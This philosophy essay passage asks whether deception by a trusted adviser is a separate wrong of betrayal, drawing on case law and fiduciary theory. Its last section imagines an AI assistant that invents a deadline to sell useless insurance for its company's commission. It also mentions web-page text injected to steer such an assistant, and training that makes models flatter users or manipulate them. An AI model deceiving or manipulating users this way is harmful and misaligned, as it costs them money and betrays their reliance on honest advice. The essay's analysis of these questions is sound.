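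Whether the adviser betrayed the woman then depends on whether he was on her side. If she hired him to protect her against people selling useless plans, he joined the other side when he tricked her for a commission. If he worked for a bank that sold its own insurance, and she knew it, she may have had no reason to expect loyalty, though she could still say that he had let her down. Regular customers needn't be loyal either. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* gives the example of a man who goes to his barber's rival because he needs a haircut in a hurry. He may feel like a traitor, but he never committed to using only one barber.

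The loyalty account differs from O'Neil's on two cases. In the first, the passer-by knows that the gang trusts him and then breaks his promise. He resembles O'Neil's stranger at the airport, and O'Neil may be able to deny that he betrays the gang only by saying that a promise to protect a robbery doesn't bind. In the second, the client thinks her adviser is a cheat but keeps him on. O'Neil says that nobody can betray trust she doesn't have. On the loyalty account, we can trust people in what we do while distrusting them in our attitude, as Jesus did when he kept Judas as an apostle, so the adviser can betray her too.

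The loyalty account seems right about how we use the word "betray", but the word matters less than whether there was a further wrong. An author who misses a deadline he agreed to wrongs the editor, even if "betrayal" is too dramatic a word for it. Similarly, an adviser who invents a deadline for a client's harmless form wrongs the client, because she trusted him to be honest with her and he wasn't, whether or not he took anyone else's side.

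### Correct advice that betrays

Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, separates disappointing people's trust from betraying them, two things that O'Neil joins. Hinchman uses "disappointing" people's trust to mean not doing what they trust you to do. He argues that you can do either one without the other.

In his main example, Ben promises to harvest the crops of two friends, Albert and Andrew, while they are away. Then locusts swarm over Ben's farm and Albert's next door, and Ben fights the locusts instead of harvesting. Andrew lives farther away and his crops are safe, so Ben owes him an apology. He owes Albert only an explanation, because harvesting in the swarm would have damaged Albert's crops more than leaving them. Although Ben didn't do what he promised Albert, he was faithful to the purpose of the promise.

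O'Neil can accommodate this, although it seems to conflict with O'Neil's own condition that the obligation must be specific. If Ben's promise to Albert no longer required him to harvest once the locusts came, he broke no prior obligation and so didn't betray Albert. Hinchman thinks promises work this way, and that an unexpected change can make the obligation lapse rather than merely outweigh it.

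The adviser can't use Ben's excuse, even if he invented the deadline to get the woman to buy a plan she needed. Hinchman thinks it plausible that a promise is the only kind of assurance that someone can fail to live up to without betrayal. The adviser told her that the offer closed at midnight, which was not a promise, and she trusted him to tell the truth. He would have a better excuse if he had promised never to ring her in August and then rung to warn her that her policy was about to lapse.

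Hinchman also holds that correct advice can betray trust. Suppose an adviser recommends a plan because it suits his own needs, which happen to resemble his client's. She gets the right plan, but only by luck, because he wasn't responding to her needs. For Hinchman, to trust someone is to rely on them as a source of reasons, and an adviser who invites trust takes responsibility for being a good source. So Hinchman can count it as a betrayal when an adviser recommends a useful plan only for the commission, even without a false deadline. O'Neil could agree, provided the adviser had undertaken to put the client's needs first.

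But on Hinchman's account betrayal needn't be a moral wrong. He imagines someone from a warm place who promises to grill at a picnic and then doesn't because it is nearly freezing, not knowing that people where the picnic is held grill in the cold. She misunderstands what she agreed to, and so betrays the others' trust, but it may be wrong to resent her for it. Someone using this account to defend the separate-wrong view would therefore have to show more than that the adviser betrayed the woman. This is easy in the adviser's case, because he didn't misunderstand anything.

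### Unfair terms

Greenspan includes trust in her explanation of why manipulation is wrong in general. She thinks that an approach based on the target's autonomy and one based on trust "supplement and support each other". A manipulator interferes with people's ability to decide for their own reasons, and he violates the trust that people who deal with each other take for granted. She unites the two approaches by arguing that he sets up unfair terms of exchange, taking more than his fair share of power over the other person's choice.

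Trust gives the complaint practical force. A manipulator may not care that he has failed to respect someone as a reasoner, but he needs her trust to continue, and she can withdraw it. Greenspan compares some cases to an imagined version of the Ulysses story, in which he has himself tied to the mast to resist the sirens and his crew uses the opportunity to mutiny. Ulysses gives up his freedom voluntarily, but only for one purpose. The woman who stops checking what her adviser tells her has also given up some control, and he uses it for a purpose she didn't intend.

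Greenspan thinks manipulation violates trust more in some relationships than in others. On the most natural reading, the stranger and the adviser both set unfair terms, and the adviser's are worse because the woman allowed him more control. This comes closest to the aggravation view.

Relationships can also make manipulation more acceptable. A friend may try to cheer you up by steering your attention to the good things in your life, and a teacher may show more enthusiasm for a subject than she feels. We often allow this as part of their role. If the woman had asked her adviser to push her because she puts things off, she would have had much less reason to complain about pressure, though she might still object to an outright lie. A stranger would not have had that permission. So trust doesn't always make the same tactic worse, and we have to ask what the truster has allowed.

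### Whether anyone counts one wrong twice

The adviser can't have committed six separate wrongs by inventing one deadline, though he could be said to have manipulated the woman, lied to her, abused her trust, broken his undertaking, been disloyal and betrayed her. The manipulation in this case was the lie. If lying is wrong because it invites trust insincerely, the wrong of lying already includes the abuse of trust, and adding it again would count it twice. Treating Greenspan's two approaches as two wrongs risks the same mistake, since she offers them as parts of one complaint. The loyalty account avoids double counting because the adviser's disloyalty is his betrayal. He could also be disloyal without manipulating anyone, by telling the insurer how much money the woman has.

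One objection to O'Neil's account is that a wrong that can never occur alone only makes another wrong worse. If so, his account is just the aggravation view. But consider a guest who promises not to steal from you and then does. He can't break that promise without stealing, yet he seems to have done two things wrong, because you have a right to your property and he also gave you his word. If trust creates an obligation on its own grounds, as a promise does, the same reasoning applies to the adviser.

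It is harder to tell whether trust creates such an obligation, because the adviser, unlike the stranger, both had the woman's trust and had undertaken to advise her. We can separate the two by comparing her with a second client, who doesn't trust him and keeps him on only because changing advisers is a nuisance. He tells both women the same lie, and neither loses anything. He breaks his undertaking to both, but on O'Neil's account he betrays only the first woman's trust. The claim that he treated her worse than the second client is much less obvious than the claim that he did worse than the stranger. If he didn't treat her worse, the further wrong was the broken undertaking, and he would have committed it whether or not she trusted him.

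## How courts and statutes count a breach of trust

Judges and lawmakers have to judge how much worse the adviser acted than the stranger when they decide what to charge him with, how long to imprison him and what he must pay back. They have treated betrayal in several ways, often for reasons that have little to do with betrayal. Their decisions therefore support the separate-wrong view less than they would if they had always treated betrayal as a wrong of its own.

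### Petty treason

From 1351 until 1828, some killings in England were petty treason instead of murder. According to the Bodleian Libraries' research guide *Legal history*, these were killings by people who owed their victims particular "faith and obedience". A wife who killed her husband committed petty treason, as did a servant who killed a master or a priest who killed his superior.

The case of Catherine Hayes, tried in London in 1726, comes close to a comparison of penalties for equal harm. She plotted with two lodgers, Thomas Billings and Thomas Wood, to kill her husband. All three were responsible for the same death, but the men were charged with murder, punishable by hanging, while she was charged with petty treason, for which the penalty for a woman was burning. Hanging replaced burning only in 1790, as the legal historian Pilarczyk notes in *petit treason*.

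*Petit Treason in Eighteenth Century England* (Gavigan, 1990) calls petty treason an aggravated offence, and a wife faced that charge instead of a murder charge. This looks most like the aggravation view. So does the wording Parliament used after abolishing the offence. Under the *Offences Against The Person Act, 1861*, a killing that would once have been petty treason is "murder only, and no greater offence".

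But trust can't have been what made the killing worse, because a husband who killed his wife committed only murder, though she had probably trusted him as much as he trusted her. Pilarczyk says that the law treated a wife's killing of her husband as a crime against the social order. Petty treason therefore protected people who were owed obedience, and we can learn little from it about what the adviser owed his client.

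### Fraud by abuse of position

Section 4 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, is more relevant to him. It covers people in positions where they are expected to safeguard, or not act against, another person's financial interests. They commit fraud if they dishonestly abuse that position, intending to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss.

The *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* quote a list of such relationships from the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform. The list includes professionals and their clients, so section 4 would cover the adviser but not the stranger. Such a relationship can also arise within a family or in voluntary work. One example in the notes is a carer who has access to an elderly person's bank account and puts the money into his own risky business.

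A barrister's guide, *Fraud by Abuse of Position s4 Fraud Act 2006*, describes the case of Susan Bailey, a financial administrator at a power company who gave herself a £33,000 pay rise and took about £175,000 from her employer in total. In a case like hers, prosecutors must prove that the employee dishonestly abused her position, but not that she lied. This fits the separate-wrong view, which holds that people can betray trust without manipulating anyone.

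The Act, however, creates a single offence of fraud, which a person can commit by making a false representation, failing to disclose something they have a legal duty to disclose, or abusing a position. The maximum sentence is ten years in every case. The stranger and the adviser both commit fraud by false representation when they invent the deadline, and the adviser also commits it by abusing his position. The offence is the same, but a judge may well give the adviser a longer sentence, since English sentencing guidelines treat abuse of trust as a sign of greater blame.

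The Act also doesn't require anyone to lose money. In the case of the refunded plan, the adviser is guilty because he lied to earn a bonus and so intended to make a gain. But the stranger is guilty too, because false representation doesn't require a loss either. So the lack of a loss requirement doesn't show that Parliament saw a further wrong in the breach of trust.

### A heavier sentence

U.S. federal judges start from guidelines that convert the seriousness of a crime and the offender's record into a recommended range of months in prison. Section 3B1.3, *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2013), adds two levels of seriousness if abusing a position of trust significantly helped the offender commit or conceal the crime. Offenders who used a special skill get the same increase. In fiscal year 2025, 1,077 people, or 1.8% of everyone sentenced,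 received the increase for one reason or the other (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Sentenced Individuals Receiving Chapter Three Guideline Adjustments*).

One person whose sentence it raised is Christon Brewer, who posed as a wealthy and experienced investor, took more than 150,000 dollars from at least ten people and spent the money on himself. His recommended range, which had begun at 21 months, rose to 27 to 33 months with the increase, and the judge gave him 33. Judge King's opinion in *United States v. Christon Brewer* (2025) upheld the sentence on appeal.

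In form, this is the aggravation view, in which there is one crime and the abuse of trust makes it more serious. Judges may not apply the increase if the offence level already includes the abuse of trust, because that would count it twice.

But the reason for the increase is closer to the harm-only view. According to King, its central purpose is to punish people who exploit a position that gives them "the freedom to commit a difficult-to-detect wrong". The U.S. Sentencing Commission's commentary applies the increase to a lawyer who embezzles from a client while serving as the client's guardian, but not to an ordinary bank teller who steals. Customers trust the teller too, but he has little discretion and so is easier to catch. The commentary treats trust much as it treats a special skill, as something that makes a crime easier to commit or hide.

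The rule requires that the offender's position help him, so it covers abuse of trust better than betrayal. The increase would probably not apply to an adviser who put an unsigned leaflet through the woman's letterbox, unless his position helped him in some other way.

A victim's confidence is not enough either. King says the relationship must be something like a fiduciary's, in which one person undertakes to act in another's interests. King contrasts Brewer with a man who recruited investors for a fraud through his country club. The increase didn't apply to that man because, although his fellow members may have trusted him, he had never presented himself as a broker. The increase does apply to impostors. Brewer argued that he had no position of trust to abuse because he had only pretended to be an adviser. King answered that what matters is the offender's position in relation to the victim,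 and that people can acquire such a position by pretending. This fits the earlier point that Madoff's clients had no less reason to complain when the friendship was faked.

American courts disagree about whether the victim of the crime has to be the person who trusted the offender. Rozen, in *Abandoning the Victim Requirement*, compares two people convicted of tax offences, in which the victim is the government, after they took money from the companies they worked for and didn't pay tax on it. One appeals court applied the increase to Grama Bhagavan, who had deceived his firm's minority shareholders. Another refused to apply it to Anita Guidry, because the government had not placed her in a position of trust. Rozen thinks the courts reach the same results in most other kinds of case. In 2012, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire followed the approach in Bhagavan's case,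 holding that the text doesn't require a relationship of trust with the victim.

If betrayal wrongs only the truster, as O'Neil holds, it is odd that betraying some shareholders should lengthen an offender's sentence for cheating the government. The longer sentence makes more sense on the harm-only view, since Bhagavan's control of the firm could have made the tax evasion easier to hide.

### Undue influence

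Under the doctrine of undue influence, English courts can cancel gifts and contracts that people made because someone had improper influence over them. The courts sometimes presume the influence instead of requiring proof. The leading early case is *Allcard v Skinner* (1887). Mary Allcard had joined an Anglican sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given a great deal of money to its superior, Miss Skinner. The sisterhood's rules forbade her to seek outside advice without permission. She waited about six years after leaving before asking for the money back, and she lost because of the delay. But the Court of Appeal thought she could otherwise have recovered what remained of it, although nobody had shown that Skinner pressured her.

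Lord Justice Cotton explained that the court steps in on grounds of public policy, to stop people from abusing the influence that such relationships give them, and "not on the ground that any wrongful act has in fact been committed". A 2002 Court of Appeal judgment, available on BAILII, an online library of case law, quotes his explanation.

The House of Lords' *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001) decided several appeals together, mostly concerning wives who had mortgaged their homes to secure their husbands' business debts. According to Law Journals' *Undue Influence* (2014), claimants who rely on the presumption of undue influence now have to prove that there was a relationship of trust and confidence and that the transaction calls for explanation. The other side then has to produce evidence that the influence was not improper, typically by showing that the person entered the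 transaction after "full, free and informed thought", in the words of the 2002 judgment.

The presumption can therefore count against people who may have done nothing wrong. In Maitland Chambers' summary of *Kenneth Hart & Ors v Susan Burbidge & Ors* (2013), a mother made a transfer that deprived her sons of gifts in her will, while her daughter was her sole attorney. The judge found no evidence that the daughter had coerced her or turned her against her sons, but still found that the mother had trusted and depended on her daughter in the way *Etridge* describes.

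In the insurance case, the woman would have to show that she trusted her adviser with her money and that buying cover she already had calls for explanation. Buying a useful plan at a fair price would not call for explanation. She could still try to cancel the contract because the deadline was a lie, but so could the stranger's customer.

The harm-only view explains this rule best. Trust matters here because it can deprive people of the independent judgement that normally protects them, and because influence inside a close relationship is hard to prove. A court can apply the presumption without finding a betrayal.

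### Giving up a profit that cost nobody anything

Trustees, company directors and solicitors are fiduciaries (some writers would add the developers of AI assistants). In English law, fiduciaries who make an unauthorised profit from their position have to hand it over, even if the person they act for has lost nothing.

In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took it for himself. Lord Chancellor King made him hold the new lease for the child and hand over the profits. The child had lost nothing, since he couldn't have had the lease anyway. King admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was the only person who could not take the lease, but he thought the consequences of letting trustees keep such leases were obvious.

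*Boardman v Phipps* (1966) goes further. Tom Boardman was the solicitor to a family trust that owned a minority of the shares in a badly run company. While acting for the trust, he learned enough to see that the company would be worth much more if someone reorganised it. The trust was not in a position to buy the remaining shares, so he and one of the beneficiaries bought them with their own money and turned the company round. They made a large profit, and the trust's shares rose in value too. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that they had to account to the trust for their profit, less a generous allowance for their work.

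Of all these rules, this one looks most like the separate-wrong view, because the fiduciary is liable even if he caused no loss and tricked no one. In the useful-plan case, the adviser might have to give the woman his commission even if she kept the plan, if he was her fiduciary and had not told her about the commission. The stranger would not owe her this payment. Cicero's Roman agent likewise had to give up even a small profit.

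However, the rule also catches people who seem to have betrayed nobody. The Lords accepted that Boardman had acted honestly, and two of the five would have let him keep the money. He had also made the trust richer, so liability without loss does not prove that there was a betrayal.

### From the law to the wrong

Most of these rules have a practical explanation, such as deterrence, that doesn't require the adviser to have acted any worse than the stranger. Suppose the authorities catch half of all strangers who sell useless plans and fine them 2,000 euros each. On average, each sale costs a stranger 1,000 euros in fines. If the authorities catch only a fifth of advisers, because their clients don't check, the fine for an adviser has to be 5,000 euros to cost him as much on average. His fine is two and a half times as large only because he is harder to catch.

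Other rules exist because proof is difficult. A beneficiary can seldom show what a trustee knew, or whether he tried as hard as he could to get the lease for her before taking it himself. If trustees could keep any profit that cost the beneficiary nothing, she would have to prove such things every time. A rule that takes away all such profits spares her this, but it is sometimes unfair to someone like Boardman.

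Deterrence is a reason to take the profit away from the fiduciary, but it would work as well if the money went to the state. The money goes to the beneficiary instead, which suggests that she has a complaint of her own. But a defender of the harm-only view can answer that few people would sue if they couldn't keep the money.

The US Sentencing Commission appeals to blame as well as detection, writing in its background note (Justia, *Role in the Offense*, 2005) that people who abuse positions of trust or special skills "generally are viewed as more culpable". Like the surveys of moral judgements, this is evidence of what people think, but it doesn't explain why they think it. Someone who holds the harm-only view also blames the adviser more, because he could foresee a greater loss.

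The absence of a legal remedy is also poor evidence that no wrong occurred. If a close friend invents an illness to make someone cancel a holiday, that person usually cannot sue, but few people would conclude that the friend did nothing wrong. Courts have good reasons to stay out of friendships, regardless of what friends owe each other.

### The dispute over treason

There is a similar argument about treason. Traitors usually spy, sabotage or kill, which are already crimes, so it is unclear what a charge of treason adds. In 2022 Lord Bethell proposed a new treason offence in the House of Lords, and other peers objected partly for this reason. Lord Anderson pointed out that a child who kills his parents betrays the family bond, but parricide is simply a type of murder.

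Westeren replies in *Against Treason* that treason is a distinct wrong because it undermines a reasonably just state, not because it is a betrayal. Traitors make it harder for themselves and their fellow citizens to fulfil obligations they cannot fulfil without the state. On his account, a murder committed to undermine such a state is therefore worse than an ordinary murder. He adds that this doesn't settle whether treason should be a crime. Its overlap with other crimes may make a separate offence unnecessary, but the overlap can't show that treason isn't a separate wrong.

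This supports the separate-wrong view less than it might seem to, because the wrong Westeren describes depends on damage to an institution that everybody needs. He thinks treason is worse the more likely it is to cripple the state. His account resembles Cicero's complaint that the faithless agent attacks a safeguard we all share, and defenders of the harm-only view can accept that complaint.

Westeren also reports a challenge from the legal scholar Dennis Baker, who compares theft by a burglar with theft by someone who breaches the victim's trust. Trespass is wrong even if the burglar finds nothing to steal. It isn't clear that betrayal is wrong when nothing is stolen, and if it is, the wrong doesn't seem very serious. Similarly, even if O'Neil is right that a lie that causes no loss still insults the client, the insult may not be very serious.

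Westeren's main objection to explaining treason as betrayal is that most citizens have never promised their country anything, and their compatriots expect little of them. The double agent George Blake similarly said in his defence that he had never belonged to Britain and so couldn't betray it. The adviser has no such defence, because he undertook to look after the woman's interests. He is more like the head of a security agency in one of Westeren's examples, who promises to keep her country's secrets and then hands them to an enemy. Westeren accepts that betrayal may explain part of what is wrong in such cases. But he describes the betrayal as a breach of promise, so even here the further wrong may be the broken undertaking and not the misuse of anyone's trust.

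## Whether an AI assistant can betray a user, or only its developer can

The adviser had agreed to look after the woman's interests, so it was clear who owed her what. It is less clear when the false deadline comes from an AI assistant. Suppose she has used one for fourteen months to plan her spending. It is called Clara, writes in the first person and stores what she has typed about her children. One evening she asks whether she needs more insurance. The reply recommends the useless plan and adds that the offer closes at midnight. The company that runs the assistant earns a commission on the sale, and she pays the 2,000 euros without checking anything.

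The harm-only view already covers this case. The trick was likely to work because the woman had stopped checking, and it makes no difference whether she had stopped because she trusted a man, a firm or an AI assistant. But the separate-wrong view requires someone who had an obligation to her and broke it. Clara, the assistant, may not be the kind of thing that can have obligations, and the woman may never have thought about the company.

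### Relying on software and trusting it

According to Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, most philosophers have followed Baier in thinking that we can trust only agents, and can at most rely on objects. On Hawley's account, for instance, trust requires a commitment, which a climbing rope has not made. On this view, we can trust people, countries and companies, and perhaps some complicated technology if it has a kind of agency.

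An assistant can produce the words of a commitment. Clara's replies might include a promise always to be straight with her, but the company could remove that habit in the next update. *The Illusion of Friendship* (2026) accepts that people experience generative AI as a friend because it converses in ordinary language and often sounds empathic, but denies that it is a moral agent or a true friend. Anyone who thinks some AI system can take on commitments and answer for breaking them will disagree. O'Neil's conditions for betrayal don't require the betrayer to be human, so such a system could betray people. We would then have to ask whether Clara is such a system, and its friendly tone is no evidence that it is.

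The Prindle Institute's *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?* suggests that people who think a chatbot has no intentions may trust it for that reason. Someone who thinks everyone is trying to mislead them might prefer a source that can't want to. The woman might turn to Clara because she is tired of salesmen. This would be mere reliance, like relying on a coin toss to be fair, and she would be wrong to think Clara is fair, because the company earns a commission even if the assistant has no motives.

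Nguyen thinks that we can trust objects too. On his account, to trust something to do a task is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that it will do the task, and also to deflect questions about that disposition. A novice climber who keeps reminding herself that ropes hardly ever break is relying on the rope without yet trusting it. Experienced climbers trust the rope because they no longer think about whether it will break. After another driver hit Nguyen's car head-on, he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of them, but he could no longer put his suspicions out of mind.

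Nguyen's account fits the woman's relation to Clara well. It also fits young children, whose trust is a problem for O'Neil's account, since Nguyen's toddler eats whatever his father hands him without any view about what fathers owe. But trust, as used so far, involves expecting someone to honour an obligation or commitment. Nguyen describes something closer to deference, which is accepting an adviser's or assistant's answers without checking them.

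Nguyen also thinks that objects can betray us, though not in a way that helps the separate-wrong view. We feel betrayed by a failing memory because we had made it part of how we think and act, and it has stopped working as a part should. He says he isn't trying to show that simple objects are open to moral criticism. So the woman could appropriately feel betrayed by Clara even if Clara had not wronged her. Conversely, Nguyen says that he might be furious with Apple's manufacturing staff for failing to meet their commitments, but wouldn't feel betrayed by people so distant. If so, the woman's sense of betrayal may be a poor guide to who wronged her, because she feels it most strongly towards whatever is closest to her.

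### Friends, services and the companies behind them

Sanford Goldberg, whom Nguyen discusses, thinks that when a phone fails us, our sense of betrayal is really directed at the company that made it. Nguyen answers that we often ask about the object rather than its maker, as when a climber wonders whether an old rope is still safe. He adds that the makers of some technology, including machine learning systems, no longer fully understand or control it.

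The example of the rope doesn't apply to Clara's case, because the manufacturer parted with the rope years ago, whereas the company still runs the assistant and can change it at any time. The point about control is more serious, but the company is still responsible, just as a man who can't control his dog is to blame if he invites children to stroke it.

Schneier, in *AI and Trust*, also attributes the betrayal to the company behind the assistant. He distinguishes interpersonal trust, which we place in a friend's intentions, from social trust, which we place in strangers because laws and security measures make them predictable. We trust an airline to provide rested pilots without knowing any of them. Because we use the same word for both, we confuse the two kinds of trust and treat companies that sell us services as friends. Schneier expects people to make the same mistake even more easily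 with AI, because assistants converse with us and will know a great deal about our lives. He calls today's internet services "double agents", which seem to work for us but also work for their owners. A chatbot might recommend an airline because the airline had paid the company a kickback, and the user would not suspect it because she would be thinking of the AI as a person.

On this view, the company can betray the woman but Clara can't. Schneier wants the law to impose duties on companies, not on the AI itself. But if the woman has forgotten that the company exists, as his diagnosis suggests, it is odd to say that she trusted it.

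### What the company knows

O'Neil holds that people betray trust only if they know they have it, and nobody at the company has heard of the woman. Nguyen describes a case in which such ignorance would matter. Someone crossing dangerous ground steps exactly where a stranger ahead of him steps. If the stranger leads him into a bog without knowing that anyone is following, the stranger hasn't betrayed him.

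The company is in a different position because it invited people to follow. It can also know that users trust it without knowing their names, just as a baker knows that his customers trust him to keep glass out of the bread even if he couldn't name half of them. Suppose the company's records show that seven in ten users buy what the assistant recommends without opening another page. This doesn't prove trust, since some of them may be in a hurry, but the company could hardly claim to be surprised that many of them trust it.

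O'Neil's account excuses a company that never looks at its records, just as it excuses a careless adviser who has no idea that his clients trust him. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, does not excuse the company. He argues that developers are fiduciaries of long-term users of their assistants, and that their duty of care includes a duty to find out whether those users are being harmed. A user who reads one reply at a time may not notice that she has been drifting for months, but the developer could see the drift in its data. If it could detect such a pattern and doesn't, it has breached its duty even if it could not have prevented the harm. A company may make conversations unreadable to itself to protect privacy, but not to avoid learning about harm. Lange admits that watching users closely is also a form of power over them.

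### What the company owes

On O'Neil's account, trust doesn't create the obligation that the trusted party breaks, so the company can betray the woman only if it already owes her something. It owes her the truth, as the stranger on the telephone did. If it knows that she trusts it not to lie to her, that may be enough for betrayal, as it is for the stranger at the airport who steals the luggage. But the adviser also broke an undertaking to look after her interests, and we need to know whether the company gave her one.

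Lange thinks it did, through the design of the assistant. A company that builds an assistant for advice or companionship makes it express attentiveness and concern, which invites people to rely on it. He thinks fiduciary doctrine typically treats such an undertaking as binding even if the terms of service deny it. The undertaking's strength depends on what the system is for, how much it invites users to disclose, and how long the company designed the relationship to last. Someone who asks a chatbot about insurance once has probably received no undertaking, but the woman probably has, since Lange thinks a general assistant used for months, with a store of personal information, passes the threshold. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, reaches a similar conclusion because companies design assistants to behave like human advisers. To the objection that a tool can't have duties,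 he replies that the duties can fall on the companies.

A teddy bear that plays the words "I'll always be your friend" doesn't commit its manufacturer to friendship. Parents know that the bear can't give advice, but the woman asks Clara about her money, and the company intends her to act on the answers. That arrangement can plausibly be read as an undertaking to give her honest advice, though not to be her friend.

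Lange holds that fiduciaries owe loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and that they can breach these duties without harming anyone. He compares the company to a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits. She breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the conflict of interest behind her decision is itself the wrong. Lange thinks a company likewise breaches its duty when it tunes its assistant to keep people using it when that isn't in their interests. If he is right, the company wrongs the woman even if Clara recommends a useful plan and never mentions a deadline.

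Part of his reason, however, is that nobody can rely on judgement distorted by a conflict of interest. A defender of the harm-only view can agree and treat the duty as a precaution, like the rule that required Boardman to give up his profit. Another of Lange's examples is harder to treat this way. A developer makes its assistant disagree with users more often because it thinks this is better for them. It announces the change, gives its reasons and expects to lose business. Lange thinks the developer breaches good faith even if it is right, because users who had set up the assistant differently never authorised the developer to impose its view of their good. The case involves no deceit or conflict of interest, and perhaps no harm, but it is also less obvious that anyone has done wrong. Newspapers often change their layout for their readers' good, and few readers think they should have had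 a say.

### The objection to information fiduciaries

The legal scholar Jack Balkin had earlier proposed that online platforms should be "information fiduciaries" of their users. Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, fear that the idea encourages complacency about the platforms' power and leads people to give up too early on stronger regulation. Khan and Pozen, in *Symposium*, a summary they wrote for a law blog, set out several objections, with Facebook as their main example:

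- Its directors already owe duties to shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders, particularly while advertisers are the only customers who pay.
- Doctors and lawyers apply expertise to each client's case, but Facebook supplies access to a network. It collects personal data because that is the price it has set, and not because it needs the data to provide the service.
- Clients normally understand and approve the main terms of a fiduciary relationship, yet surveys suggest that over two-thirds of Facebook's users don't know that it collects data to classify their interests and traits.

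The point about expertise is much weaker against Clara, because it gives the woman individual advice and needs to know about her savings to do so. The point about consent still applies, since she doesn't know about the commission. But her ignorance seems to be part of her complaint rather than a reason to think she has none.

*A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (Tuch, 2020) answers the point about directors. In Delaware, the US state whose company law Khan and Pozen discuss, directors must pursue profit within the law. A director who deliberately makes the company break its legal obligations can be liable even if the breach was profitable. So if a company had a legal duty to its users, its directors would have to respect it. Tuch adds that a self-interested party can still have fiduciary duties, and that self-interest may be why we need them. This is a good answer for a lawmaker,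 but it doesn't help a user today. Conversational agents have no such legal duty, as Erickson notes, and directors can lawfully ignore a duty that is only moral.

Lange answers Khan and Pozen mainly by claiming less than Balkin did. He applies fiduciary duties only to long-term use of assistants and leaves open whether they apply to platforms in general. He also offers his account as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, and as a complement to regulation. The conflict between users and shareholders remains, and Lange thinks it is in one respect worse for assistants than for financial advisers. An adviser's commission is at least separate from her advice, but companies often build their interest in engagement into an assistant's training. He wants companies to separate the teams responsible for engagement from those responsible for training, and to submit to independent review.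 If that doesn't neutralise the conflict, he says, the conflicted activity must stop. A company that earns its money from that activity would have to find another business, which is close to what Khan and Pozen said about Facebook.

Still, their objections mostly concern whether lawmakers should create a duty, and they don't show that the company owes the woman nothing. Someone who promises the same evening to two people can keep only one of the promises, but has an obligation to both people.

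### Trust in a character

Even if the company had undertaken to advise the woman honestly and knew that she trusted something, O'Neil holds that it betrays her only if her trust honours it as a company that would reliably respect its obligation to her.

But the woman may have thought well of Clara rather than the company. Perhaps her good opinion still belongs to the company, because the company is responsible for the answers that earned it. In Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Roxane admires the author of letters that she believes Christian wrote. Cyrano wrote them, so her admiration belongs to him. But readers can admire the heroine of a novel without thinking well of the novelist, and the woman's opinion of Clara may be like that.

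We would have to ask the woman whom she trusted. If she says "they wouldn't let it lie to me", she honours the company, and it can betray her trust. If she says that the company is as greedy as any other but Clara is on her side, she has honoured only a character. She still trusted, because people can trust even when the conditions that would make trust plausible don't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as one way for trust to be unwarranted. But in that case nobody has failed to live up to her opinion.

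Some users may not see the assistant this way either. In the user study *AI and My Values* (2026), 65% of participants accepted that AI can understand human values, but only 35% believed that it can have them. Someone who thinks Clara has no values can hardly expect it to respect an obligation.

On O'Neil's account, then, a company could avoid betraying its users by making the character so convincing that they forget who runs it. Madoff's false friendships raised the same problem, and commitments solve it in the same way. The woman can complain that the company broke its commitment, whatever she thought of Clara. But in this version of the case, she can't also complain that the company betrayed her trust in it.

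### Using trust placed in something else

Abuse of trust seems to fit the case better, because someone can abuse a person's trust without being the one they trust. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes fraudsters who clone a voice from a short recording, call one of the speaker's relatives and ask for money for an invented emergency. If they clone a daughter's voice to deceive her mother, they wrong the mother by using her trust in her daughter, though she has never trusted the fraudsters and doesn't know they exist. Similarly, the company can use the woman's trust in Clara even if she distrusts the company.

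*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes this situation, in which users trust an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals that conflict with theirs. Erickson lists covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance as the harms. A recommendation with a hidden commission would be covert advertising. Surveillance can wrong people who never lose anything by it, as a lodger wrongs his landlady by reading her diary. Erickson's emphasis on trust as a source of unequal power is compatible with all three views, because anyone can agree that a fake friend is dangerous.

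To count the abuse as a separate wrong, we need an explanation that doesn't depend on who was trusted. O'Neil's 2012 explanation, that abuse is a failure of gratitude for trust, doesn't obviously work here, since the fraudsters have no reason to be grateful for the mother's trust in her daughter. We might instead say that they used something meant for someone else, as a forger does who signs another person's cheque. That explains why the daughter has a complaint too. It works less well for Clara, a character the company invented, because the woman's trust wasn't meant for any real person. The company used the character to win her trust and then sell her insurance. This looks more like an elaborate trick than a second wrong, though a defender of the separate-wrong view could say that inviting trust in order to misuse it is already wrong before the trick begins.

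Sometimes an outsider abuses the user's trust. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people who use their own AI agents to manipulate others from attackers who tamper with someone else's agent, and from advertisers or tool providers who influence it through contracts and default settings. If the insurer hid text on a web page that made Clara recommend the plan, the insurer abused the woman's trust. If the company betrayed her trust at all, it did so only by failing to guard against such tampering.

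### When nobody intended the trick

An assistant might invent deadlines even if there is no commission and nobody at the company wanted it to. AI models learn from human-written text, including a great deal of sales talk, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that they may reproduce the manipulative strategies in it without being instructed to. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which many developers use, can add to the problem because it rewards a model for answers that human raters prefer. Lange says that this systematically makes models flatter people, whatever the company's business model, because raters reward agreement. Raters might also reward replies that get people to finish things they have put off, and the model might learn that an urgent deadline does this well.

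*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) says we must distinguish failures of reliability from strategic deception. This case doesn't fit easily into either category. Misreading the date on a brochure would have been an ordinary mistake. Here the false deadline appears because false deadlines make people act, but nobody chose it for that reason. Those who think manipulation requires intent will say nobody manipulated the woman. Still, the reply influenced her only by tricking her, and her financial loss is the same whether or not we call it manipulation.

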